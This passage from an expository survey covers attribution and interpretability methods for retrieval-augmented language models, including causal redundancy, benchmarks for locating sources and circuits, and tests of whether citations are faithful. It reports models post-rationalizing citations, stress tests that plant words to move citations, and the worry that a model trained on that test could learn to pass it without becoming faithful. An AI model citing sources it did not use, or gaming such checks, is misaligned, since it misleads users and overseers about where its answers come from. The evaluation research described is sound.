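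To test whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues found heads in which several positions contributed to the answer, then removed the two largest attention scores separately and together. Removing both consistently had a larger effect than the two separate removals added together. Researchers had documented preemption in large language models, but not simultaneous redundancy, in which several components act at once and each would have been enough. Mueller left this question open in 2024, noting that contributions usually add up, which leaves each one detectable. Edin and colleagues' result looks like simultaneous redundancy, but they measured it inside the heads, without letting later components respond, rather than in the model's final answer.

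Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways. It recomputes softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. It treats the rescaling factor $S$ as a constant. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. Suppose the three attention scores in the example are 4, 4 and 0. The third passage's weight is then 0.9% at the normal temperature and 6.3% at GIM's setting of 2. Raising the score of either of the first two passages now takes more weight from the third, less useful one, so the two terms no longer nearly cancel and the gradient is several times larger.

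Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models and six datasets by deleting tokens cumulatively, which can reveal redundant tokens that single deletions miss. GIM had the best scores in most combinations of model and dataset. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, its comprehensiveness score for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.69, compared with 0.65 for AttnLRP and 0.46 for gradient times input. AttnLRP did better on a small Qwen model, scoring 0.61 against GIM's 0.51. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the higher temperature affects gradients in several ways, so they can't be sure that correcting for redundancy caused the improvement.

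### Links that do not form a chain

Mueller objects to relying on counterfactual tests for two reasons: causes can be redundant, and dependence need not carry over from one step to the next, as in the example of the hiker and the boulder. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an arithmetic version of the second problem. Let $x$ be 3 if $z = 1$ and −3 if $z = 0$, and let $y = |x|$. Then $x$ depends on $z$, and $y$ depends on $x$, but $y$ is 3 whatever $z$ is. Similarly, a passage could change the state of an attention head that the answer depends on without changing the answer.

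If researchers kept only the components that affect the final answer, they would lose parts of the explanation. Other researchers had mapped a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. It included a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained how that feature arose. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the answer and found a chain leading to it, which starts with features that respond to particular numbers, continues with features for sequences, and then reaches features for increasing sequences. Mueller recommends treating each link as a claim about only the two components it connects, and not inferring that one component affects another through a third unless all the information between them has to pass through that third component.

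### What the remedies cost

If several passages repeat a fact, the simplest remedy is to delete them together. Testing every combination of five passages takes only 31 deletions, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads alone. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set by adding one component at a time, and also recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as a restoring patch does. A greedy search can miss a pair if neither component has an effect by itself. Larger deletions also take the model further from its ordinary inputs.

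The model's memory of the date is harder to remove than the passage because it isn't in the prompt. The experimenter could ask about an invented tower whose date the model can't have memorised, but that changes the question, and *MemoReason* found that models reasoned worse over documents with fictitious names. The experimenter could also disable the components that recall the date, but other components might then recall it, or the model might become worse at reading the passage.

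An interaction term measures how far two sources depart from simple addition:

$$I = y(1,1) - y(1,0) - y(0,1) + y(0,0).$$

The interaction is −1 when either source is enough, 0 when their contributions add, and 1 when both are needed. Measuring it takes four runs for each pair. The result also depends on whether it is computed on probabilities or logits. In the earlier table of invented probabilities for ContextCite, the sentences about the date and the fair have an interaction of $0.98 - 0.95 - 0.73 + 0.50 = -0.20$ on probabilities, which looks like partial redundancy, but only about −0.05 on logits. Even a clear interaction of −1 can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because both give the same results in the four runs.

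Freezing later components can stop them from compensating for a deleted passage, but the experimenter has to know which ones to freeze. A passage affects the answer only through attention, so if we froze every attention head at the position where the model writes the answer, deleting the passage could not change the next token, and every passage would seem irrelevant. The experimenter has to freeze the backups but not the components that relay the passage, which requires most of the knowledge that the experiment was supposed to provide. Freezing only the rescaling factor, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, removes one artefact and is much easier, because the experimenter doesn't need to know which heads are backups.

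### Whether one source produced the answer

With preemption, there is a single answer to which source the model used. The model with a backup used the passage. Edin and colleagues make the same point with the example that cancer didn't kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, even if he would have died of it had nobody shot him in Sarajevo.

Theories of causation differ on how to describe overdetermination, but they usually give both sources a role. Suppose two people start a forest fire and either match would have been enough. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, each match is a cause. Under Halpern's later definition, the cause is the pair, and each match is part of it. Edin and colleagues hold that if two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and each shot is fatal, both soldiers are fully responsible. None of these views supports giving each source a score of 0, as leave-one-out does.

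Definitions of causation disagree more deeply when contributions are unequal. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half of one. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts Jane as a cause of his death. Halpern's later definition does not, unless Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. In that case Jane is part of the cause, even though what actually happened is the same. Dyrkolbotn finds this dependence on Julie's options unjustified and prefers to ask whether someone contributed. The same difficulty could arise when a model has firmly memorized "1889" and also receives a passage about that year's World's Fair. Its memory would correspond to the full dose and the passage to the half dose.

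More precise measurements would not settle this disagreement. An overseer can still test whether the model gives the date without the passage, whether the passage is enough when the model has no memory of the date, and which components carried the date in the original run. If the components that recall the date from memory were inactive in that run, these results identify the passage as the evidence the model used. If both routes were active and either was enough, there is probably no further fact about which one the model used, and a 50–50 split is only a convention for dividing the credit.

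## Testing the measures on cases where the source is known

Researchers often evaluate an attribution method by deleting the words it ranks highest and measuring how far the answer's probability falls. But deleting a word and recording the change is itself an attribution method, called leave-one-out. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the test therefore measures how similar the two methods are, and a low score doesn't show which of them is wrong.

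To show the problem, they compared leave-one-out with two other methods on a BERT model that classified film reviews. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE keeps a span and replaces the other words with padding tokens. Higher scores are better.

| How the test altered the review | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the top-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
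| Replacing them with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Padding over the words ranked as unimportant | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method ranked first when the test altered the text the same way the method does. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and searches directly for the explanation that scores best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This search easily beat LIME, the strongest of the usual methods, and took less time. The paper argues that anyone who defines quality by those two scores has no reason to use any other method.

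The same thing happens with retrieved text. Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, on Qwen3-8B and a set of multi-step questions. Removing AttriBoT's top-ranked segment lowered the answer's log-probability about twice as much as removing ContextCite's. But ContextCite was slightly better at predicting the effects of random deletions, which its regression is fitted to predict.

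### Prompts that reveal the source

Experimenters can instead build prompts for which they know where the answer came from. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) first asked each question without a passage to get the model's answer from memory. They then added a passage that gave a different answer and did not mention the original one. If a model's answer from memory is that Newport County football club has its headquarters in Newport, and the passage gives Ankara, then the answer "Ankara" must come from the passage and "Newport" from memory.

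They used four kinds of prompt:

- One passage contradicts the model's memory.
- One passage is irrelevant but contains a tempting wrong answer, such as a wrestling company's headquarters in Santiago.
- Two passages contradict the model's memory and each other, for example by giving Ankara and Calgary.
- One passage is irrelevant and the other contradicts the model's memory.

They ran the two-passage prompts in both orders. The questions came from four datasets, two with passages about one sentence long and two with passages more than ten times as long. The five models ranged from GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Qwen2.5-7B.

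Sun and colleagues tested four methods. Token ablation replaced each token with a padding token. Integrated gradients started from a prompt made entirely of padding and took ten steps, fewer than the usual minimum of 20. The attention method used the weights of a single last-layer head, the one that added most to the answer's logit. The fourth method, MechLight, was their own. It scores every head in the model by how much it directly favours the answer the model gave over the rival answer:

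$$S_h = r_h \cdot u_{\text{given}} - r_h \cdot u_{\text{rival}},$$

where $r_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds at the final position and $u$ is the column of $W_U$ for each answer. MechLight then takes the attention weights of the highest-scoring head as its scores for the input tokens.

One test measures how much a method's scores reveal about the source. If $Y$ is the true source and $X$ contains the method's five highest scores in each passage, the scores remove a share $I(Y;X)/H(Y)$ of the uncertainty about $Y$, where $I(Y;X)$ is the mutual information between the two and $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$. Another test averages 1/rank for the answer word in the passage, so third place counts as 0.33.

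| | Token ablation | Integrated gradients | Attention | MechLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed, one conflicting passage | 19.8% | about 9% | about 9% | 16.5% |
| Uncertainty removed, two passages | 17.9% | lower | lower | 24.9% |
| Locating the answer word, one conflicting passage | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.147 | 0.345 |
| Locating the answer word, two passages | – | 0.436 | 0.162 | 0.526 |

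Even the best method removed only a quarter of the uncertainty. Token ablation did well on some combinations of model and dataset and badly on others, while MechLight was more consistent. Integrated gradients usually ranked the answer word high but revealed little about whether the model had used it, perhaps because the method ranks "Ankara" high whether or not the model adopts it.

The percentages are better for comparing methods than as absolute amounts. Sun and colleagues estimated them from the sources of each example's five nearest neighbours, and five labels drawn at random are often unbalanced. If the two sources were equally common, uninformative scores would therefore appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty on average. The figures for integrated gradients and attention are below 17%, so this calculation must leave something out. A second measure, based on how well a small classifier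 predicts examples it has not yet seen, showed similar differences between the methods.

### Order, length and deletion scores

With two long passages, token ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, closer to the question, even when the answer came from the earlier one. Attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier passage. These position biases remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so the content did not cause them. Models' own tendency to rely more on some positions than others can't explain opposite biases on the same prompts, so at least one pair of methods must be adding a bias of its own.

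All the methods also got worse as passages grew longer. On ConflictQA, one of the long datasets, they often failed to rank the answer word among the top ten tokens. Sun and colleagues read 50 cases from each dataset in which the model had copied the answer from the passage but the answer was not among the top five tokens. With short passages, the top tokens were often punctuation or words such as "The". With long ones, they were often names and descriptions near the answer. In many cases they came from the question itself.

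Deletion tests would have ranked the methods differently. On Qwen2.5-7B with one long conflicting passage, attention had the highest comprehensiveness of the four methods and MechLight the lowest. On Pythia-6.9B, attention had the lowest by a wide margin. Integrated gradients came within about 1% of token ablation's comprehensiveness on both models, although over all five models it revealed less than half as much about the source. An overseer who chose a method by its comprehensiveness could therefore pick one that hardly distinguishes answers drawn from the passage from answers drawn from memory.

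### How much MechLight knows in advance

All four methods use the answer the model gave, but only MechLight also uses the rival answer, which gives it an advantage. It picks a head that favours the passage's answer over the remembered one when the model's answer came from the passage, and a head that does the opposite when it came from memory. The choice of head can therefore reveal the source even without the attention weights.

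Suppose one head always favours the passage's answer and puts 60% of its attention on the passage, while another always favours the remembered answer and puts 10% there. MechLight would pick the first head for answers from the passage and the second for answers from memory. Its scores would predict the source perfectly, even though each head's attention was the same in both cases. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a similar leak in image classification. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, masking out the object reveals the answer through the mask's position.

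Sun and colleagues did not measure how much of MechLight's lead comes from this advantage. With one conflicting passage, token ablation revealed more about the source than MechLight did, even though it doesn't use the rival answer, so the advantage was not decisive there. The test of locating the answer word includes only answers that came from a passage, so with one passage the choice of head can't reveal the source. In that case, MechLight's lead over integrated gradients was small, 0.345 to 0.310. The advantage probably explains much of MechLight's lead in identifying the source, but not all of its success. A fairer comparison would apply every method to the logit difference and choose MechLight's head in advance, using other prompts.

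The Eiffel Tower case also has no rival answer, because the passage and the model's memory both give "1889". The two terms in $S_h$ are therefore identical, so every head scores zero and MechLight can't choose one.

### When the passage agrees with memory

The main limitation of this design is that it relies on conflict between the passage and the model's memory. Conflict makes the source identifiable because only one of the two supports the answer, but an overseer is often interested in answers that both support. Sun and colleagues say that no known-source test exists for those cases. Their models were also small and had no instruction tuning, which could change how much a model relies on a passage.

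Trinh and colleagues tried to build such a test by adding the knowledge to the models. They fine-tuned three models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked multiple-choice questions with six passages in the prompt, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. They adapted four attribution methods to label each passage as known from training or new. On questions that a model could answer only after fine-tuning, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

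But the labels record whether the model had seen the passage in training, not whether it drew on its memory of the passage. A model may have memorised a document and still read the answer from the copy in the prompt, so even a perfect measure of use could disagree with the labels. Trinh and colleagues also treat a change in a passage's rank after fine-tuning as a failure. That would be right for a measure of support, but a measure of use should change if the model starts relying on memory instead.

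Their results do show how redundancy complicates a check based on correct answers. On Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, the three passages that a method called TracLLM ranked highest were enough on their own to raise accuracy as much as the full context did. Removing them eliminated only 44% of that gain, because the other passages could supply much of the same information.

### Comparing explanations with random ones

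Even without a known source, a deletion test can at least show whether an explanation does better than chance. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest and measures how much of the prediction remains. For example, suppose a model gives a film review a 78% chance of being positive, an empty input 50%, and the kept words alone 72%. The share that remains is $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50) = 0.79$. *ICE* repeats this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens, and the explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats.

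They altered the other 80% of the text in two ways, by deleting it or by filling the gaps with text from other examples. The choice could reverse the ranking of the measures. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama-3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with filled gaps, while gradients scored about 83% with both.

In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, the win rate with deletion was below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful, but most were close to chance, and only two were below 40%. The random baseline controls for the disruption that any change of the same size would cause. The test is still circular, because a method wins by predicting the effects of the chosen alteration.

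Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with how closely the explanations matched the words people had marked as reasons. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for the three models they checked, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by human agreement. An experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests one reason for the mismatch. A BERT model they trained on reading comprehension kept the same answer 64% of the time when they blanked out the questions, so a faithful explanation of this model often shouldn't highlight the question words that people would mark as essential.

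### Benchmarks for internal components

A similar problem arises in finding the components a model uses. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuit-finding methods on several models and tasks. They kept the top-ranked connections between components, replaced the values on the rest with those from a matched prompt, and scored the resulting logit difference on the same scale as a patching experiment. A score $f$ of 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with every component replaced, and 1 means it matches the full model. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes. One of their measures is the average distance between $f$ and 1, so lower is better.

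They also trained one model to complete the Mary and John sentences using a circuit they had specified, so they could measure how often a connection from the true circuit outranked one outside it.

| Method for ranking connections | GPT-2: distance from full model (lower is better) | Known circuit: ranking accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.28 |
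| Attribution patching, matched prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.81 |

On GPT-2, attribution patching did about ten times better when it took replacement values from matched prompts, as the test did, than when it used average values. On the known circuit, average values did slightly better. This suggests that the advantage on GPT-2 comes partly from using the same kind of replacement as the test, which Mueller and colleagues expected to raise scores.

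Exact patching, which attribution patching only approximates, did best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, or that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.72, so the scores did contain information about the circuit. One small model is not enough to reject exact patching, but the result is a reason not to treat it as the ground truth for judging faster methods.

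*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for new methods that other teams later submitted to the benchmark. One method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task, where random order gave 0.72. The results include no scores for the new methods on the known circuit.

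*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much higher score than any earlier entry on MIB's other measure, the area under the curve of $f$. Its method averaged 5.6, and the runner-up averaged 1.95. The method learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, replaces the values of components ranked below the cut-off, and adjusts the ranking to increase the logit difference.

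An average of 5.6 means that the chosen circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. A circuit can do this by omitting components that count against the answer, even though those components are part of how the model works. Arora and colleagues also note that large circuits dominate the area. Even if $f$ stays at 0 until the circuit contains half the model and then rises steadily to 1, the area is $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.25$, so ranking the components at random scores roughly that much. They therefore added a measure that rewards small circuits that still favour the right answer. On this measure, the standard version of their method beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on which components they ranked.

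Matryoshka attribution optimises the quantity that the benchmark measures, much as the search in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* did. Arora and colleagues regard this as a strength, because Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended optimising the task directly. That is reasonable for finding components that can produce a behaviour, but finding out what the model used in an ordinary run requires a test that also penalises circuits for outperforming the model.

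### Where the rankings agree

Integrated gradients did poorly at identifying the source in Sun and colleagues' tests but very well at finding components in MIB. One likely reason is that the tests used different baselines. Sun and colleagues used padding, so the scores reflected everything that distinguishes a real prompt from an empty one. MIB used a matched prompt that called for a different answer. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this explanation fits the earlier finding that the choice of baseline can determine how much credit a passage gets.

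The results for attention are more consistent than they appear. Weights from one last-layer head revealed little about the source. MechLight also reports attention weights, but it did much better by searching every layer for a head that favours one answer over the other. This fits AT2's advantage over average attention, which also came from counting some heads more heavily than others.

Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with theirs mainly about MLP layers, not attention heads. The agreement on attention heads is encouraging for tracing evidence from a passage, because passages can influence an answer only through attention. It is less helpful for tracing evidence from memory, because MLP layers play a large part in recalling facts.

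Even on a single task, the best method can depend on the model. Arras and colleagues tested methods on subject–verb agreement, scoring each by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the subject's place in the method's ranking. ALTI-Logit scored higher than AttnLRP on GPT-2 small (0.81 against 0.63) but lower on Llama-3.2-1B (0.62 against 0.81). Gradient times input did no better than random on GPT-2 small. Scores also depend on whether the correct subject is labeled. Arras and colleagues found that Ferrando and colleagues had labeled the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to another one. With correct labels, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

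An overseer should therefore not choose a measure from a published ranking alone. The overseer can apply Sun and colleagues' construction to any model whose internals they can read, using passages of the usual length and both orders. If a measure can't identify the source when the passage and the model's memory conflict, there is little reason to trust it when they agree.

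## Claims that an answer is grounded in its sources

Developers of retrieval systems often describe their answers as grounded in sources. When a model answers "1889" and cites a passage about the Eiffel Tower, "grounded" could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What it means here | How to test it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The cited passage gives 1889 as the opening year. | Compare the answer with the passage. | The passage gives another year, or none. |
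| Responsiveness | If the passage had given another year, so would the answer. | Substitute a plausible year, with a paraphrase as the control. | The model still answers "1889". |
| Origin | The date in the passage produced this "1889". | Trace the date through the original run, for example by patching. | The date came from the model's weights. |
| Placement | The model cited this passage because it produced the answer. | Change other things the citation might depend on, without changing where the answer comes from. | The citation moves anyway. |

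Each claim is harder to establish than the one above it, but a later claim can hold when an earlier one fails. For example, if a model misreads a passage, its answer comes from the passage, but the passage doesn't support it. A model that compares the passage with its memory and follows the passage only when they disagree is responsive to the passage, even if its answer here, "1889", came from memory.

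Some evaluations score several of these claims separately. *ProvenAI* (2026) checks whether the answer is correct, whether the cited titles match the documents known to hold the evidence, and whether removing a source changes the answer or its citations. The removal test comes closest to measuring origin, but it can miss a source the model used if the same information is available elsewhere.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the cited passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. This definition doesn't cover how the model chose which passage to cite. A model could take a date from a passage, choose its citation by looking for matching words, and still cite the right passage most of the time.

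### Checking support and responsiveness

Researchers usually automate checking whether sources support an answer with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such a check can identify answers that came from memory. They replaced a date or figure in every retrieved passage and counted an answer as remembered if the model still gave the original value. They scored each check by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen remembered answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Four entailment models averaged 0.53 on answers from six language models, where guessing scores 0.5.

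Abbas and colleagues say this happens because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That may well be true in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because they had removed the original value from every passage. All 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory cited a passage, but none of those passages contained the value in the answer. A reliable check for support would have caught all 35. The entailment models missed them because they failed to detect a wrong date, and better models could fix that. In ordinary use, though, even a perfect check would pass a remembered "1889" that the passage supports.

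In an early version of their responsiveness test, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could still reveal the original year. Correcting this, and dropping cases where the question itself contained the value, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of remembered answers from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also rose with the size of the edit, from 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. It is sensible for a model to reject an absurd date, and Abbas and colleagues say that their test measures resistance to contradicting evidence rather than where answers come from in general.

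They also tested ten scores for detecting remembered answers without editing anything. The best scores compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the disputed token. These had an average AUROC of 0.79, while scores based on deleting single passages averaged about 0.6. But the better scores mostly measured whether the model knew the answer rather than whether it had used that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages in 220 cases, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them. At most 45% of the flagged answers were actually remembered on any of the six models, so most flags would have been false alarms.

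### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues suspected that, when models post-rationalize, they choose a passage for a remembered answer by some shallow method, such as matching words. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real user queries, with five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and ran the model again.

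A bare phrase like this is no reason to cite a passage, yet Command R+ often cited the altered one. It did so in 12% of cases when Wallat and colleagues had chosen the passage at random, 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. But that figure is how often an attempt to mislead the model succeeded, so it doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

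Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four question sets and a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the", words from that answer, to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

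The control is the same prompt without the planted words. Subtracting its rate shows how many of the citations the planting caused:

| Where they planted the words, and what they counted | | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited passage; citations for the same sentence | Planted | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| | Control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passage cited for another sentence; citations anywhere | Planted | 84.1% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 89.6% |
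| | Control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passage cited for another sentence; citations for the same sentence | Planted | 13.0% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 10.8% |
| | Control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

The control rate for an uncited passage has to be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and Khan and Bhuyan always took the model's most probable token, so the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence.

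The rates of 79% to 90% are an artefact, because Khan and Bhuyan deliberately chose passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The control rate is therefore 100%, and planting the words lowered the citation rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had copied, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

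This artefact may not explain Wallat and colleagues' 55%, since they describe looking for citations of the planted statement itself. Their rates are more likely higher because Command R+ can cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage to its existing citations. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the one already cited. The experiments also used different models and rules for choosing the phrase.

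### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model did. Across the four question sets, the differences ranged from 1.6 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The only statistically significant difference was a 3.0-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth.

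The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely. On NQ, though, a 7-point improvement would have halved the original rate of 14.0%, and the experiment could have missed a smaller but still useful one. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search, although the agents had been trained to do so. The agents may cite differently when they choose their own sources.

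The result is plausible, because an agent that cites the wrong passage loses no reward if its answer is correct. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This could help, but a model might learn only to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where Khan and Bhuyan always planted them. It would then pass the test while still choosing citations by matching words elsewhere in the passage. A developer who trains on one version of the test would need a different version to evaluate the model.

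### What a moved citation shows about the answer

If planted words move a model's citation, that is evidence against the citation's placement, but very weak evidence about where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan go too far in arguing that a citation that moves was never evidence of the answer's origin. Suppose one model takes Heath Ledger's name from the article and another produces it from training, and both then cite whichever passage best matches the wording of their answer. The planted words could move both citations, even though the first model's answer came from the article.

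Even the evidence against placement has a gap, because planting words changes the prompt and the planted passage may now contain the answer. If the words were "opened in May 1889", the model could have taken the date from that passage in the second run, and citing it would be faithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change where the model gets its answer, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states. Khan and Bhuyan note that the model may have been following their prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages, since the passage it cited did contain the words of the answer after the planting. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

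A citation that doesn't move isn't necessarily faithful either. The original passage usually matches the answer's wording better than four planted words do, so a model that only matches words would often keep its citation. The 14.0% on NQ is therefore the share of citations that this planting moved, and the share of post-rationalized citations could be higher or lower.

### How one model decides to cite

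Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to study the mechanism that determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. Each prompt contained one short document and a question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?" A second version of each prompt replaced the document with a sentence of the same form about something else. The instructions told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

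After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured the logit difference between these two tokens and patched activations from one version of the prompt into the other. The main steps they found were:

1. An early MLP layer processes "Uganda" where it appears in the document.
2. The model passes this information to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both versions, but patching the internal state at this word was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state therefore seems to record that the document mentions the same country.
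3. Many attention heads and MLP layers in the middle of the network add to the preference for citing. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of that preference, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions have to hold together.
4. Later layers raise the logit of the bracket relative to the full stop.

Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's representation of the answer, here "Kampala", to be central to the decision to cite, because a faithful citation should depend on having used the document to produce the answer. But this representation was not among the most decisive causes. They conclude that the model relies heavily on matching entities between the document and the question, and that the decision to cite may run in parallel with producing the answer.

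The paper has good evidence for entity matching but weaker evidence for a parallel process. The model predicts the bracket from the position of the answer's last token, so any influence on the decision has to reach that position. The paper's maps show a cluster of late effects there. The paper doesn't trace how the model produced "Kampala", so it can't show how much the two processes overlap. Its experiment also replaced the whole document, so the country and the capital changed together. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would separate the two. If the model cited that document for "Kampala", entity matching would clearly have overridden the document's content.

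They then amplified the outputs of the components they had found by 20%, which restored more than 90% of missing citations. Weakening the outputs of a more strictly selected set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. But across the full set of questions, amplification also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents, so the components seem to control how readily the model cites rather than whether its citations are faithful. On questions that required several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%.

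All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the patching used short prompts built on a single template. Thirteen spurious citations are too few to estimate precisely how often the intervention works. Citation may work quite differently in a larger model that writes long reports.

### Can inputs and outputs be enough?

Van Dort and Heuss argue that a model's inputs and outputs alone can't show whether an answer is faithful, since the model can produce identical text whether the answer came from the source or from its training. Abbas and colleagues, by contrast, define an answer's origin by how the model responds to an edit, so they can label answers without inferring internal states.

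Van Dort and Heuss are right about a single run, but an experimenter can change the input and run the model again. That is enough to test responsiveness, and planting words can provide evidence against placement. Rerunning the model can sometimes establish origin too. If a company changed its refund period last week, a model trained before then can't have learned the new one in training. If the model gives the new period only when the company's document is in the prompt, the document is almost certainly the source.

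The results from Abbas and colleagues fit this. In 205 cases, Qwen2.5-7B couldn't give the original value without the passages. It still gave that value after the edit in only about 3% of these cases. The exceptions could be labelling errors, or the rest of the passage could have helped the model recall the value.

When a model also remembers the answer, its inputs and outputs are not enough to show how it used the source. A model that copies a date from the source and one that checks the date against memory can respond identically to every edit. Abbas and colleagues concede that a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is edited, and they describe separating what a model knows from what it uses as an open problem.

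Looking inside the model is necessary in these cases but has not yet settled them. Van Dort and Heuss found components that control citation, but they did not determine whether any particular citation was faithful. To do that, they would have to trace the answer and the citation in the same run and show that the citation depends on the computation that produced the answer.

### Citations and warnings computed from internal states

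A developer can compute a citation from the model's internal states instead of asking the model for one. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) introduced a method called MIRAGE that does this. It finds the parts of an answer whose probabilities shift when the retrieved passages are in the prompt, then uses gradients or another attribution method to find the passage tokens responsible. One criticism of external checkers in the paper is that they only find plausible sources after the answer has been written.

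MIRAGE chooses the citations instead of the model, so their placement depends only on how well its attribution method works. But that method has the weaknesses of gradients and of comparing runs with and without the passages. If the model would have produced "1889" even without the passage, MIRAGE might cite nothing, even when the model took the date from the passage.

Other methods warn when an answer isn't grounded. Lookback Lens, an early one, uses the share of attention that goes to the supplied context. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, combined two scores:

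- The external context score measures use of the passages. For each attention head, it takes the 10% of context tokens with the most attention, averages their final-layer vectors and measures how similar the result is to the vector of the token being written.
- The parametric knowledge score measures use of memory. It converts the residual stream into word probabilities before and after each MLP layer and measures how much they change.

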